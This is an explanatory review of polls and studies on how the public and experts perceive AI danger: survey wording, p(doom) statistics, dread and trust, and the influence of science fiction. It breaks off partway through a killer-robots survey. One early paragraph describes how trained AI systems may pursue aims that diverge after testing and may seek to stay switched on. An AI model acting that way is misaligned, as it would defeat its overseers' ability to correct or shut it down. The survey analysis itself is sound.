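# What drives public and expert intuitions about AI danger

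## How worried people are about AI, and how researchers ask

Perceived AI risk is how likely, or how serious, a person judges harm from artificial intelligence (AI) to be. Researchers measure it with survey questions, and the answers vary widely. Some people expect AI to end human life, others consider this science fiction, and the people who build the technology disagree among themselves. Social scientists have proposed several causes for these differences: the ordinary psychology of risk, fiction, the habit of describing AI in human terms, warnings and news events, political identity, and knowledge of the subject. Testing any of these causes requires measuring worry, which is harder than the headlines of late 2026 suggest because the same public appears alarmed or unbothered depending on the question.

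### What there is to worry about

People who say that AI worries them may be thinking of present harms, misuse or loss of control. Present harms are those that ordinary use of AI already causes or is starting to cause, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and reduced privacy. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as a fraudster cloning a voice or a terrorist getting help to make a pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems doing harm by acting in ways that people did not intend and cannot stop or correct. These categories overlap somewhat, since faked videos of politicians, for example, are misuse but are already happening.

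The worry about losing control of AI comes partly from how it is built. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding the behaviour they like, rather than writing down its aims line by line. Training can leave the system with aims that match the intended ones during testing but diverge from them later. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. The worry does not depend on AI systems hating anyone, because agents with very different goals may seek the same means, such as staying switched on (researchers call this instrumental convergence).

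An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The term refers to the size of the harm, however it comes about, so it includes misuse if a terrorist's pathogen is bad enough and excludes trivial losses of control, such as a software agent deleting the wrong folder. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term began as slang and still has no agreed time frame. Pollsters nearly always ask a narrower question, about extinction or "the end of the human race", which leaves out futures in which people survive but have no say in what happens, so someone could put extinction at 2% and p(doom) at 20% without contradiction.

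More Americans worry about AI's nearer, more familiar harms than about human extinction, and they worry more strongly. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,099 US adult citizens in late March and early April, 63% were "very concerned" about misleading deepfakes, 45% about AI replacing human jobs, 44% about it creating harmful weapons and 37% about it reinforcing societal biases. Only 18% were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey released on March 30, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs.

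Human control is a partial exception. In the YouGov survey, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", a larger share than for jobs or weapons. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But oversight can decline without machines resisting correction, for example when a hospital lets software decide who gets a bed and stops checking its decisions.

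### American opinion in autumn 2026

For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, interviewers asked a national sample of adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the combined 73% reported in headlines. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll's live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, so they can reach people who would never sign up for an online panel.

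The question's wording makes it easy to express concern. "Could potentially" hedges twice, so a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly say they are concerned, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. The question also doesn't specify how AI would cause the harm, so the 73% figure doesn't specifically measure fear of rogue machines. When the interviewers asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking mainly of human misuse.

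Two weeks earlier, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet *Politico*, on September 13–15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, added that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The word "terrified" comes from the headline writer; the pollsters asked about the size of the risk, and people can rate a risk as moderate without feeling afraid.

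Both polls came just after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the leading companies to slow down together. Quinnipiac's release opened with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. In YouGov's spring poll, only 45% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", so the new results could be read as a 28-point rise in worry in six months.

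That conclusion is not safe, because YouGov asked what AI *will* do and Quinnipiac asked what it *could* do. YouGov also offered "not sure" on the screen, and 18% chose it, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%, which closes about a third of the gap. The rest could come from the wording, the presence of a live interviewer, a real change in opinion, or all three. Comparing YouGov's own surveys over time is cleaner. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported in 2023 that YouGov had found 18% of people very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Three years later, after the technology had improved enormously, YouGov's spring survey found 18% and 27%.

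### One public, many answers

Pollsters have asked about extinction in several other ways. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three dangers from a list as the most likely causes of human extinction. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults in April 2023, and in summer 2024 it asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write three likely causes in their own words. The share of people counted as worried about AI ranges from about three in four to one in twenty-five.

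| What the pollsters asked | Where and when | Result for AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | US, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | US, spring 2026 | 45% very or somewhat | YouGov |
| How much do you worry, in daily life, about AI's negative effects? | US, April 2023 | 28% a fair amount or more | Rethink Priorities |
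| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | US, April 2023 | 22% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| Which causes of extinction are likeliest? (list, up to three) | US, August 2025 | 16% picked AI | YouGov |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | US, April 2023 | 9% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| Which three things are likeliest to cause extinction? (own words) | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% mentioned AI | Rethink Priorities |
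| Which one cause of extinction is likeliest? (list) | US, April 2023 | 4% picked AI | Rethink Priorities |

Some of this spread comes from the word "concerned". Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents can take it to mean how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so people who take the second meaning can answer "very concerned" even if they think extinction is unlikely. The organisation therefore asked about worry in daily life, and 72% said they worried only a little or not at all. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found a similar split among 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026. While 27% thought it likely humanity would go extinct because of AI, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

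Questions where people pick causes from a list measure how AI ranks among dangers. In the 2025 YouGov list, nuclear war came first with 55%, ahead of climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). A person might give AI a one-in-six chance of ending humanity and still leave it out if three other things seemed worse. The limit on picks can also produce differences between groups. Republicans chose AI somewhat more often than Democrats (18% against 12%), but 56% of Democrats had used one of their picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. So the result does not show that Republicans rate the danger from AI higher than Democrats do.

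The share of people who name AI also depends on whether the pollster mentions it. About 17% of respondents to a 2023 YouGov poll picked AI or robots from a list, while 9% of Britons named it without one. That gap may understate the effect of the list, because nearly all the British respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's picked about two each. The extra answers would tend to raise the British percentages, and climate change was indeed higher without a list (58%, against 38% with one), but AI was lower. Rethink Priorities guessed that either people don't think of AI until someone suggests it, or they do but think it would look silly to write down.

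Most research on perceived AI risk is American, so it is useful that the open question has also been asked outside the United States. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on public awareness of such risks, asked it of Americans and Dutch people, and Rethink Priorities reports that roughly 7% and 11% of them, respectively, named AI. The three countries look rather alike, at least on this measure, but this is thin evidence that a cause of worry found in the United States works the same way elsewhere, and none of it is from after 2024.

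### The 1% answer and the 15% answer

Asking for a number seems to get rid of vague words, but researchers then have to decide how to summarise the answers. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

Ten imaginary respondents are enough to see how. Suppose that they give the following probabilities:

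1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60%, 80%

The most common answer is 1%, which three people gave; the other seven all gave different answers. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth answer (10%) and the sixth (20%). The mean is about 26%, because the few very large answers pull it up. A newspaper could report that Americans most often put the risk at 1%, that the typical American puts it at 15%, or that three in ten think extinction is at least as likely as not. All three headlines would be true of these ten people, but a reader who saw only one would be misled about the other two.

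The example shows a cluster of people whose p(doom) is near zero and a long tail of people with higher estimates, so the public has no single p(doom) for a theory to explain. A cause of worry might move some people out of the cluster or push the tail further up, and these changes would affect the median very differently. The numbers are also less reliable than they look, because the answer format can itself shift the probabilities people state.

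The words people choose to describe a risk also correspond only loosely to their numerical estimates. In the 2023 survey, most people called extinction from AI within 50 years "not at all likely" or "only slightly likely". Someone who would put the chance at 15% may well choose "only slightly likely" from a list, although few people would board an aeroplane with a 15% chance of crashing.

### From a correlation to a cause

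In 2023, Rethink Priorities found a strong correlation in survey answers between expecting AI to do more harm than good and worrying about it in daily life. Worry was less strongly correlated with expecting extinction or expecting AI to surpass human intelligence. One possible explanation is that people dwell more on concrete troubles, such as losing a job, than on extinction. Rethink Priorities also suggested that the question about good and harm may capture every complaint people have about AI, so it would correlate with worry whatever the worry was about. Worry could also come first, with anxious people rating everything about AI as harmful, and the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

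Polls that ask about AI in different ways are hard to compare. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities estimated 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may well have brought something frightening to mind. It had also offered fewer answer options and used a different, smaller sample. Any of these differences could have affected the results, but nobody knows by how much.

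Researchers can solve this problem with a survey experiment, in which they randomly assign people in one sample to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. To test Monmouth's phrase, researchers would show it to half the respondents and show the other half a plainer description. Random assignment spreads anxious people, older people and Republicans about evenly across the two groups, so if the groups are large, a clear difference in their answers must come from the text.

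Because studies use different scales, researchers compare their results using a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average). On a seven-point scale of worry with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.1 is a shift of 0.15 points, and an effect of 0.5 is a shift of 0.75 points. If worry follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of worry to the 54th, and an effect of 0.5 moves them to the 69th. Under the same assumption, the smaller effect would raise the share of concerned people from YouGov's 45% to about 49%, and the larger one would raise it to about 65%. No one would notice the smaller effect in conversation, but the larger one would change the politics of AI if it lasted.

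Small effects also require large samples to detect. A researcher needs about 64 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 by the usual statistical standard, and around 1,600 in each group for an effect of 0.1. A study of 200 people that finds no effect of a film clip on worry therefore rules out a large effect but provides almost no evidence about a small one.

Experiments are limited too, because they measure how a text affects people who have just read it, in a few quiet minutes with nobody arguing against it. They don't establish whether such texts explain why the public is already worried. That also depends on how many people encounter them in ordinary life and how long the effect lasts.

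### Why not simply ask people for their reasons?

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his chief concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. This is a good reason and may be his real one. But a truck driver who disliked AI because of a film or a general distrust of big companies would probably give a reporter the same reason, since it comes to mind first and is the easiest to defend. He wouldn't necessarily be lying, because people often have the feeling first and find the argument afterwards, and they can have trouble telling the two apart themselves.

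Embarrassment can also distort the answers. People may play down a fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. In 2023, Rethink Priorities tried to get around this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people will attribute to others what they hesitate to admit themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held the view themselves. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether some people were hiding their worry or were just poor at guessing what others think.

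For these reasons, people's explanations for their worry are best treated as hypotheses. Researchers could test Theusch's by checking whether drivers worry more than people of the same age and schooling whose jobs look safe, or by showing a random half of a sample a report on driverless trucks and seeing whether their worry rises.

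## Dread, familiarity and trust

In the 1970s psychologists began asking why some hazards frighten people more than others. The number of deaths could not fully explain the difference, since cars kill far more people than nuclear power stations do but cause much less alarm. The resulting theories apply to unfamiliar technologies in general, and they suggest that people who worry about AI may be reacting to it as they would to any powerful new technology that they don't understand and didn't ask for.

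### The psychometric paradigm

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the standard method, known as the psychometric paradigm. Researchers ask people to rate a list of hazards on several scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether science understands it. The researchers average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. For example, hazards that people rate as fatal are often ones they also rate as uncontrollable, so the two scales carry much of the same information. A statistical technique called factor analysis replaces a group of correlated scales with a single score.

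Slovic's work produced two scores for each hazard. "Dread" combines severe consequences, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. "Unknown" combines newness, effects that are delayed or hard to observe, and poor understanding by scientists or the people exposed. The two scores place each hazard on a map, and in principle its position helps predict how much people fear it.

The largest test of this map clearly supports only one of its two dimensions, dread. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI. One sample of 2,360 people rated the hazards on nine of the usual scales, and another 1,506 people rated how risky they were. The nine scales accounted for 82% of the variation in average riskiness ratings, and most of that came from one factor that looked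 like dread. The second factor explained barely more than the third, and it didn't match "unknown" well, because newness and unfamiliarity were tied at least as closely to the first. *Public health crisis as a stress test* describes a similar problem with American ratings of COVID-19 and mpox, where the standard scales did not always group into dread and unknown.

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* goes further, saying that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. This seems to contradict the 82% figure, but part of the disagreement probably arises because Hussain and colleagues predicted the average rating of each hazard, and averaging removes the differences between people. If half of a sample rates AI at 2 out of 7 and the other half rates it at 6, a model can predict the average of 4 perfectly without predicting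 who gave which rating. The paradigm may therefore be good at explaining why people in general fear a nuclear accident more than a bicycle, but much worse at explaining why one person fears AI and their neighbour doesn't.

### Where AI falls on the map

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues measured both factors for generative AI, which produces text and images. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT), to rate seven digital hazards. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

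| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least known of the seven, but it ranked fourth on dread and second lowest on overall risk, so its unfamiliarity did not make it seem dangerous. Individual workers' ratings showed the same pattern. Those who gave generative AI a higher dread score also rated it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while the unknown score had almost no relationship with risk (−0.05).

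The link between dread and perceived risk tells us less than it seems to, because one of the dread scales ran from "common" to "terrifying", and calling AI terrifying is nearly the same as calling it risky.

Carbone and colleagues also defined generative AI for the workers with examples such as ChatGPT, so the workers were comparing an office tool with stolen passwords. Someone picturing a loss of control over AI would have reason to rate it near the top of almost every scale, since the harm would be involuntary, uncontrollable, possibly fatal, and new even to experts. AI covers too many things to have a single place on the map. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do or be within a decade, on a risk scale from −100 to +100. Criminals misusing AI scored +68 and AI determining warfare +66,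 while AI being humorous scored −23.

Other evidence counts against novelty as a major cause of worry. *Appendix C* to a January 2019 report on American attitudes lists how likely and how damaging people thought 15 global risks were. AI and synthetic biology, probably the least familiar hazards on the list, tied for the lowest likelihood at 45%, and only climate change scored lower than AI on impact. If novelty were the main cause, worry should also fade as people get used to the technology. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and finds no improvement, although more people had started using AI. YouGov's figures on extinction also barely changed between 2023 and 2026.

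When researchers compare individuals at one point in time, those more familiar with AI tend to worry about it less. In the German survey, people who felt more prepared to deal with AI saw less risk in it, but the correlation was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. It is also unclear whether familiarity reduces worry, since people who find a technology alarming may avoid learning to use it.

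### Does one feeling drive both risk and benefit?

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something's risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who likes the idea of AI tends to see it as useful and safe, while someone who dislikes it tends to see it as useless and dangerous. The theory therefore predicts that perceived risk and perceived benefit move in opposite directions. This is surprising because actual risks and benefits often go together. A powerful drug usually has worse side effects than a weak one, and people would not accept a dangerous technology that did nothing useful.

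Researchers have nonetheless repeatedly found the opposite relationship in people's judgements. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) traces the finding to Alhakami and Slovic (1994) and lists gene technology and nuclear energy among the fields where researchers have applied the same approach. In Brauner and colleagues' study of AI, statements that seemed riskier also tended to seem less useful (a correlation of −0.52 across 71 statements), and people who saw more risk overall tended to see less benefit (−0.64 across 1,100 participants).

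These correlations are strong by the standards of survey research, but they don't prove that a feeling causes them. People can judge "AI is misused by criminals" to be both risky and useless to nearly everyone without using a mental shortcut. The correlation across people is better evidence, though it could also come from people who have thought about AI and reached a consistent view. Researchers could test this better by giving a random half of a sample information only about AI's benefits, then asking everyone about its risks. If the informed half rated the risks lower despite learning nothing about them, a general feeling would be the most likely reason.

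Public ambivalence seems to count against the theory. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison online survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,519 US adults, conducted in October 2025. Respondents first read a description of AI, including a statement that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision". They then rated how risky and how beneficial AI would be on five-point scales. About 86% thought it would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 60% of respondents expected both. Similarly, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences and 52% agreed that it would have valuable unintended outcomes, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

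This is compatible with the affect heuristic, which predicts that people who see more risk will see less benefit. People with mildly mixed feelings can still answer "somewhat" to both questions. The survey's age groups are harder to reconcile with the theory. Americans aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to expect large benefits for society (31% chose one of the top two answers) and the second most likely to see large risks (53%). Those aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect either (20% and 44%). An overall feeling about AI probably explains much of what people say about its risks, but it can't explain everything.

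### Risky for society, less risky for me

Eom and colleagues asked their questions three times, about society, the average American and the respondent. They repeated the questions for generative AI. The table gives the share of people who chose one of the top two of five answers.

| | Society | The average American | You personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: risk | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| AI: benefit | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |
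| Generative AI: risk | 40.3% | 32.0% | 23.1% |
| Generative AI: benefit | 21.7% | 18.6% | 21.1% |

People were twice as likely to see a high risk for society as for themselves, yet they expected about the same benefit for both. This also fits poorly with the affect heuristic. If a single feeling drove both judgments, people should have expected more benefit for themselves, since they saw less risk there.

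The obvious explanation is optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things happen to other people. Carbone and colleagues measured it by asking their Italian workers to compare their own risk from cybersecurity threats with that of people of the same age and IT expertise. On a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to +2 (much more), the non-IT workers averaged −0.56 and the IT workers −1.12. Most people can't be at lower risk than the average for their peers unless a few people carry nearly all the risk.

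But optimism about oneself can explain only part of the American gap, the difference of about 11 points between respondents' answers for the average American and for themselves. It can't explain the larger difference, about 14 points, between their answers for society and for the average American, because neither answer is about the respondent.

One reason for that larger step may be that society can suffer in ways that no particular person does. Faked videos could damage an election without doing much to any one voter. A harm that ruins one life in fifty is also a serious social problem but a small risk for each individual. If so, it was sensible for people to give different answers. Another possibility is that people judge their own lives by experience and the state of the country by the news. An office worker who has used AI only for emails and a recipe has little personal reason for alarm.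 The survey can't separate these explanations, and they may all be partly right.

The gap suggests that few of these respondents were thinking about extinction, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should expect to be killed too, unless they think it will happen after they die.

Many Americans are uneasy about AI despite the low personal figure. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. People who think the personal risk is moderate may still expect it to outweigh a small personal benefit.

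### Age and gender

In the Wisconsin survey, younger adults saw more risk for society than older adults did. The share choosing the top two answers fell from 57.4% among people aged 18 to 25 to 52.7% at 26 to 35, 47.3% at 36 to 64 and 44.1% at 65 and over. Women chose them more often than men (51.0% compared with 45.1%). If the underlying worry follows a bell curve, the youngest and oldest groups differ by about a third of a standard deviation, and women and men differ by about 0.15 standard deviations. Answers differed almost not at all by party or education.

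The age pattern doesn't hold in Germany, where Brauner and colleagues found that older people saw more risk (a correlation of 0.20) and that gender was not significantly related to perceived risk. The countries may really differ, but the survey questions also differed. The Germans rated personal risk from particular uses of AI, while the Americans rated the risk to society from AI as a whole. A 20-year-old may feel able to handle AI and still think it will be bad for the country, while a 70-year-old may worry mostly about being tricked by it. Age is therefore a poor basis for a general theory of who fears AI.

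### Judging the makers instead of the machine

People who can't assess an AI system can still judge whether to trust its makers, much as airline passengers who can't inspect the engines can form an opinion about whether the airline hides its faults. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that distrust is central to public conflicts over risk and that these conflicts don't come from ignorance or irrationality. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of hazards*, found that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk mainly for hazards that people knew little about. The idea fits AI well, but the study surveyed only 91 students at one American university, long before chatbots were widely used.

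Trust in AI companies is different from trust in the technology. A person can believe that a chatbot gives good answers and still suspect the company behind it of putting profit ahead of safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured trust in AI companies, AI technologies and government separately. If serious harm depends on how careful the companies are, distrust of them is a reasonable ground for worry and should not be classed as a bias.

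Americans have very little of this trust. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. The 74% with little or no trust is close to the 73% who were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but the similar totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers. The overlap could be anywhere from 47% to 73% of the public, and would be about 54% if the two answers were unrelated.

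*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* treats trust in science as far more important than trust in institutions. The Wisconsin data support this for benefits but hardly for risks. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much authority they gave to science. Of those who gave it the most, 36.6% chose one of the top two answers for benefit to society, compared with 18.0% of those who gave it the least. For risk, the figures were 48.4% and 52.9%, and the middle group was lower than either, at 44.4%. The result for benefits is partly circular, because the measure of authority includes believing that science and technology do good.

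None of these studies shows that distrust causes worry. Distrust could make people worry, but people who already fear AI could also come to distrust those who build it. A general dislike of AI could also produce both the distrust and the worry, as the affect heuristic would predict. Siegrist reviewed research on hazards of all kinds in *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) and concluded that most of it consists of surveys, which provide limited information about causes. He called for experiments to test whether trust is a consequence of people's attitudes.

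It is hard to test experimentally whether distrust of a company makes people see its AI as riskier. A news story about a company concealing a dangerous fault would lower readers' trust, but readers would also learn from it that AI has dangerous faults. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing the same AI system to everyone and changing only its maker. Half the readers would be told that the maker has a record of admitting mistakes, and the other half that it has a record of hiding them. If the second group rated the system as riskier, the difference would have to come from what they thought of the company.

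## Films and novels about AI

People who know nothing about AI companies usually know how AI goes wrong in films. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer system called Skynet becomes conscious and tries to wipe out humanity. Scientists and commentators often blame stories like this for public fear of AI. If they are right, much of that fear comes from entertainment and might ease once people learned what real AI is like.

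The British media researcher Jenny Kitzinger distrusts explanations that attribute public concerns to films. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, reports that she interviewed scientists and policymakers about new technologies and concluded that they were using science fiction as an alibi, blaming films so they could avoid answering the public's concerns. That is a reason to be suspicious of that explanation, but films could still have an effect.

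Films and novels could affect people's intuitions about AI danger in at least four ways. Cultivation theory holds that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shifts people's beliefs about the real world towards those portrayals. A single story might also change the minds of people who become absorbed in it. A brief reminder of a film might affect an opinion that someone is just forming, an effect psychologists call priming. Fiction might also give people a picture of AI that they use to think and talk about it, whether or not they believe it. Researchers have studied all four, but mostly with films and television, so much less is known about novels.

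### Years of watching

The American communication researcher George Gerbner developed cultivation theory in the 1970s to explain the influence of television. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who watch more science fiction will worry more about AI, provided that most of the stories portray it as dangerous.

The best evidence linking science fiction to fear of AI comes from Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee's 2015 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans. According to Pintér, respondents who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The link was moderate and remained after Liang and Lee controlled for demographic differences. About 26% of the sample had a medium or high level of this fear.

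Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found no comparable link with support for AI. They surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support with questions about developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI. How often people watched science fiction did not predict their support in March or how it changed by the autumn. The estimated difference in change between the least and most frequent viewers was about 0.06 points on a five-point scale, in AI's favour. The margin of error is compatible with a small shift against AI, of around 0.1 standard deviations, but not with a large one.

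Both surveys may be right, because someone can find robots frightening and still want the government to fund research on them. Six months is also a short time to test a theory about the effects of years of viewing. A person who had watched robot films since childhood would already have formed an attitude by March 2020, so the influence of those films would not show up as a change afterwards.

Brewer and colleagues found a relationship between science fiction viewing and support for AI in some groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support in the autumn was 2.89 out of 4 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who hardly watched any. Fans who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues had lower predicted support than fans who never did (1.77 compared with 2.65). News coverage of AI was mostly favourable at the time, so it may have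 made friendly robots seem more believable, while people may have talked more about the murderous ones. But these figures describe people at the extremes of the sample. Together, all the combinations of news, talk and viewing that the researchers tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

Watching science fiction can also be associated with enthusiasm for technology. People who watch more of it are more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers, for example, although series such as *Black Mirror* have portrayed the idea as horrifying. Green's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes a Penn State University study in which 379 adults aged 60 to 86 named up to three films with robot characters. The researchers concluded that familiarity with such characters may ease older people's fear of robots, even though *The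 Terminator* was among the films participants named most often.

These results are probably mixed partly because science fiction has no single message about AI. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 and asked them how particular films, series and games portray AI. The table gives a selection. Most of the remaining people thought the portrayal was both positive and negative, or weren't sure.

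| Title | Realistic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Mirror* | 56.9% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| *Her* | 54.2% | 28.7% | 14.3% |
| *I, Robot* | 51.0% | 22.9% | 20.1% |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 43.8% | 20.9% | 19.0% |
| *Wall-E* | 41.7% | 45.7% | 9.0% |
| *Terminator* films | 35.1% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| *Star Wars* films | 33.3% | 32.9% | 4.9% |
| *The Matrix* | 29.3% | 18.2% | 24.6% |

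Even the *Terminator* films seemed positive about AI to 16% of people, perhaps because a reprogrammed Terminator protects the heroes in the second one. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). Cultivation theory holds that repeated exposure to consistent messages shapes people's beliefs, so it explains little about the effect of portrayals this mixed.

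In the same survey, people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could replace human jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

Nader and colleagues found larger differences between Americans who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically and those who didn't. In the first group, 24% thought a takeover was possible, compared with 19% in the second. Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but a simple comparison of the two groups doesn't support that, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The difference in optimism was much clearer. Among people who took a side, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared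 with 64% of those who didn't.

### Absorbed in a single story

A two-hour film might have an effect that years of casual viewing do not. People who become absorbed in a story, a state psychologists call transportation, feel for its characters and stop comparing it with what they know. Psychologists have found that absorbed readers are more likely to come away with beliefs that match the story.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 29 young adults to watch *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists interview a man building a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanlike robots are. People with a clearer idea felt a closer connection between such robots and themselves, and people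 who felt that connection were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern persisted two weeks later.

The two-week follow-up is valuable because most survey experiments have none. But random assignment covers only the first step, from the film to the clearer idea. The later steps are correlations between people's answers, so people who already liked the thought of owning a robot may have paid closer attention to it. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment also had a good chance of detecting a direct effect only if it was very large, about 0.75 standard deviations.

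Most importantly, Frank's robot is friendly, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would accept such a machine, so we can learn little about fear from their results. Markus Appel and Martina Mara similarly found that people who read a short story about a robot thought the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. A story about a murderous robot might not make it seem eerier, because even a frightening story makes an unfamiliar machine more familiar.

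Viewers may also keep science fiction apart from what they believe about the real world. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and colleagues in which people later used information from a story to answer factual questions, but did so less when the story was fantastical than when it was set in ordinary life. A thriller about a dishonest bank might therefore change more minds about banks than *The Matrix* changes about AI.

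Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 Indian engineering students who had watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic, but the study doesn't establish that the films influenced their views. As Pintér points out, nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. There was also no comparison group, so half of them might have said the same after watching films on another subject.

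### Reminders of killer robots

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and newspapers illustrate articles about them with stills from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons complain that this frightens people into opposing them.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the complaint in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which they described on the website Good Authority. They compared people's reactions to "killer robots" and to a more neutral name to see whether the label mattered. To test priming, they asked everyone which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

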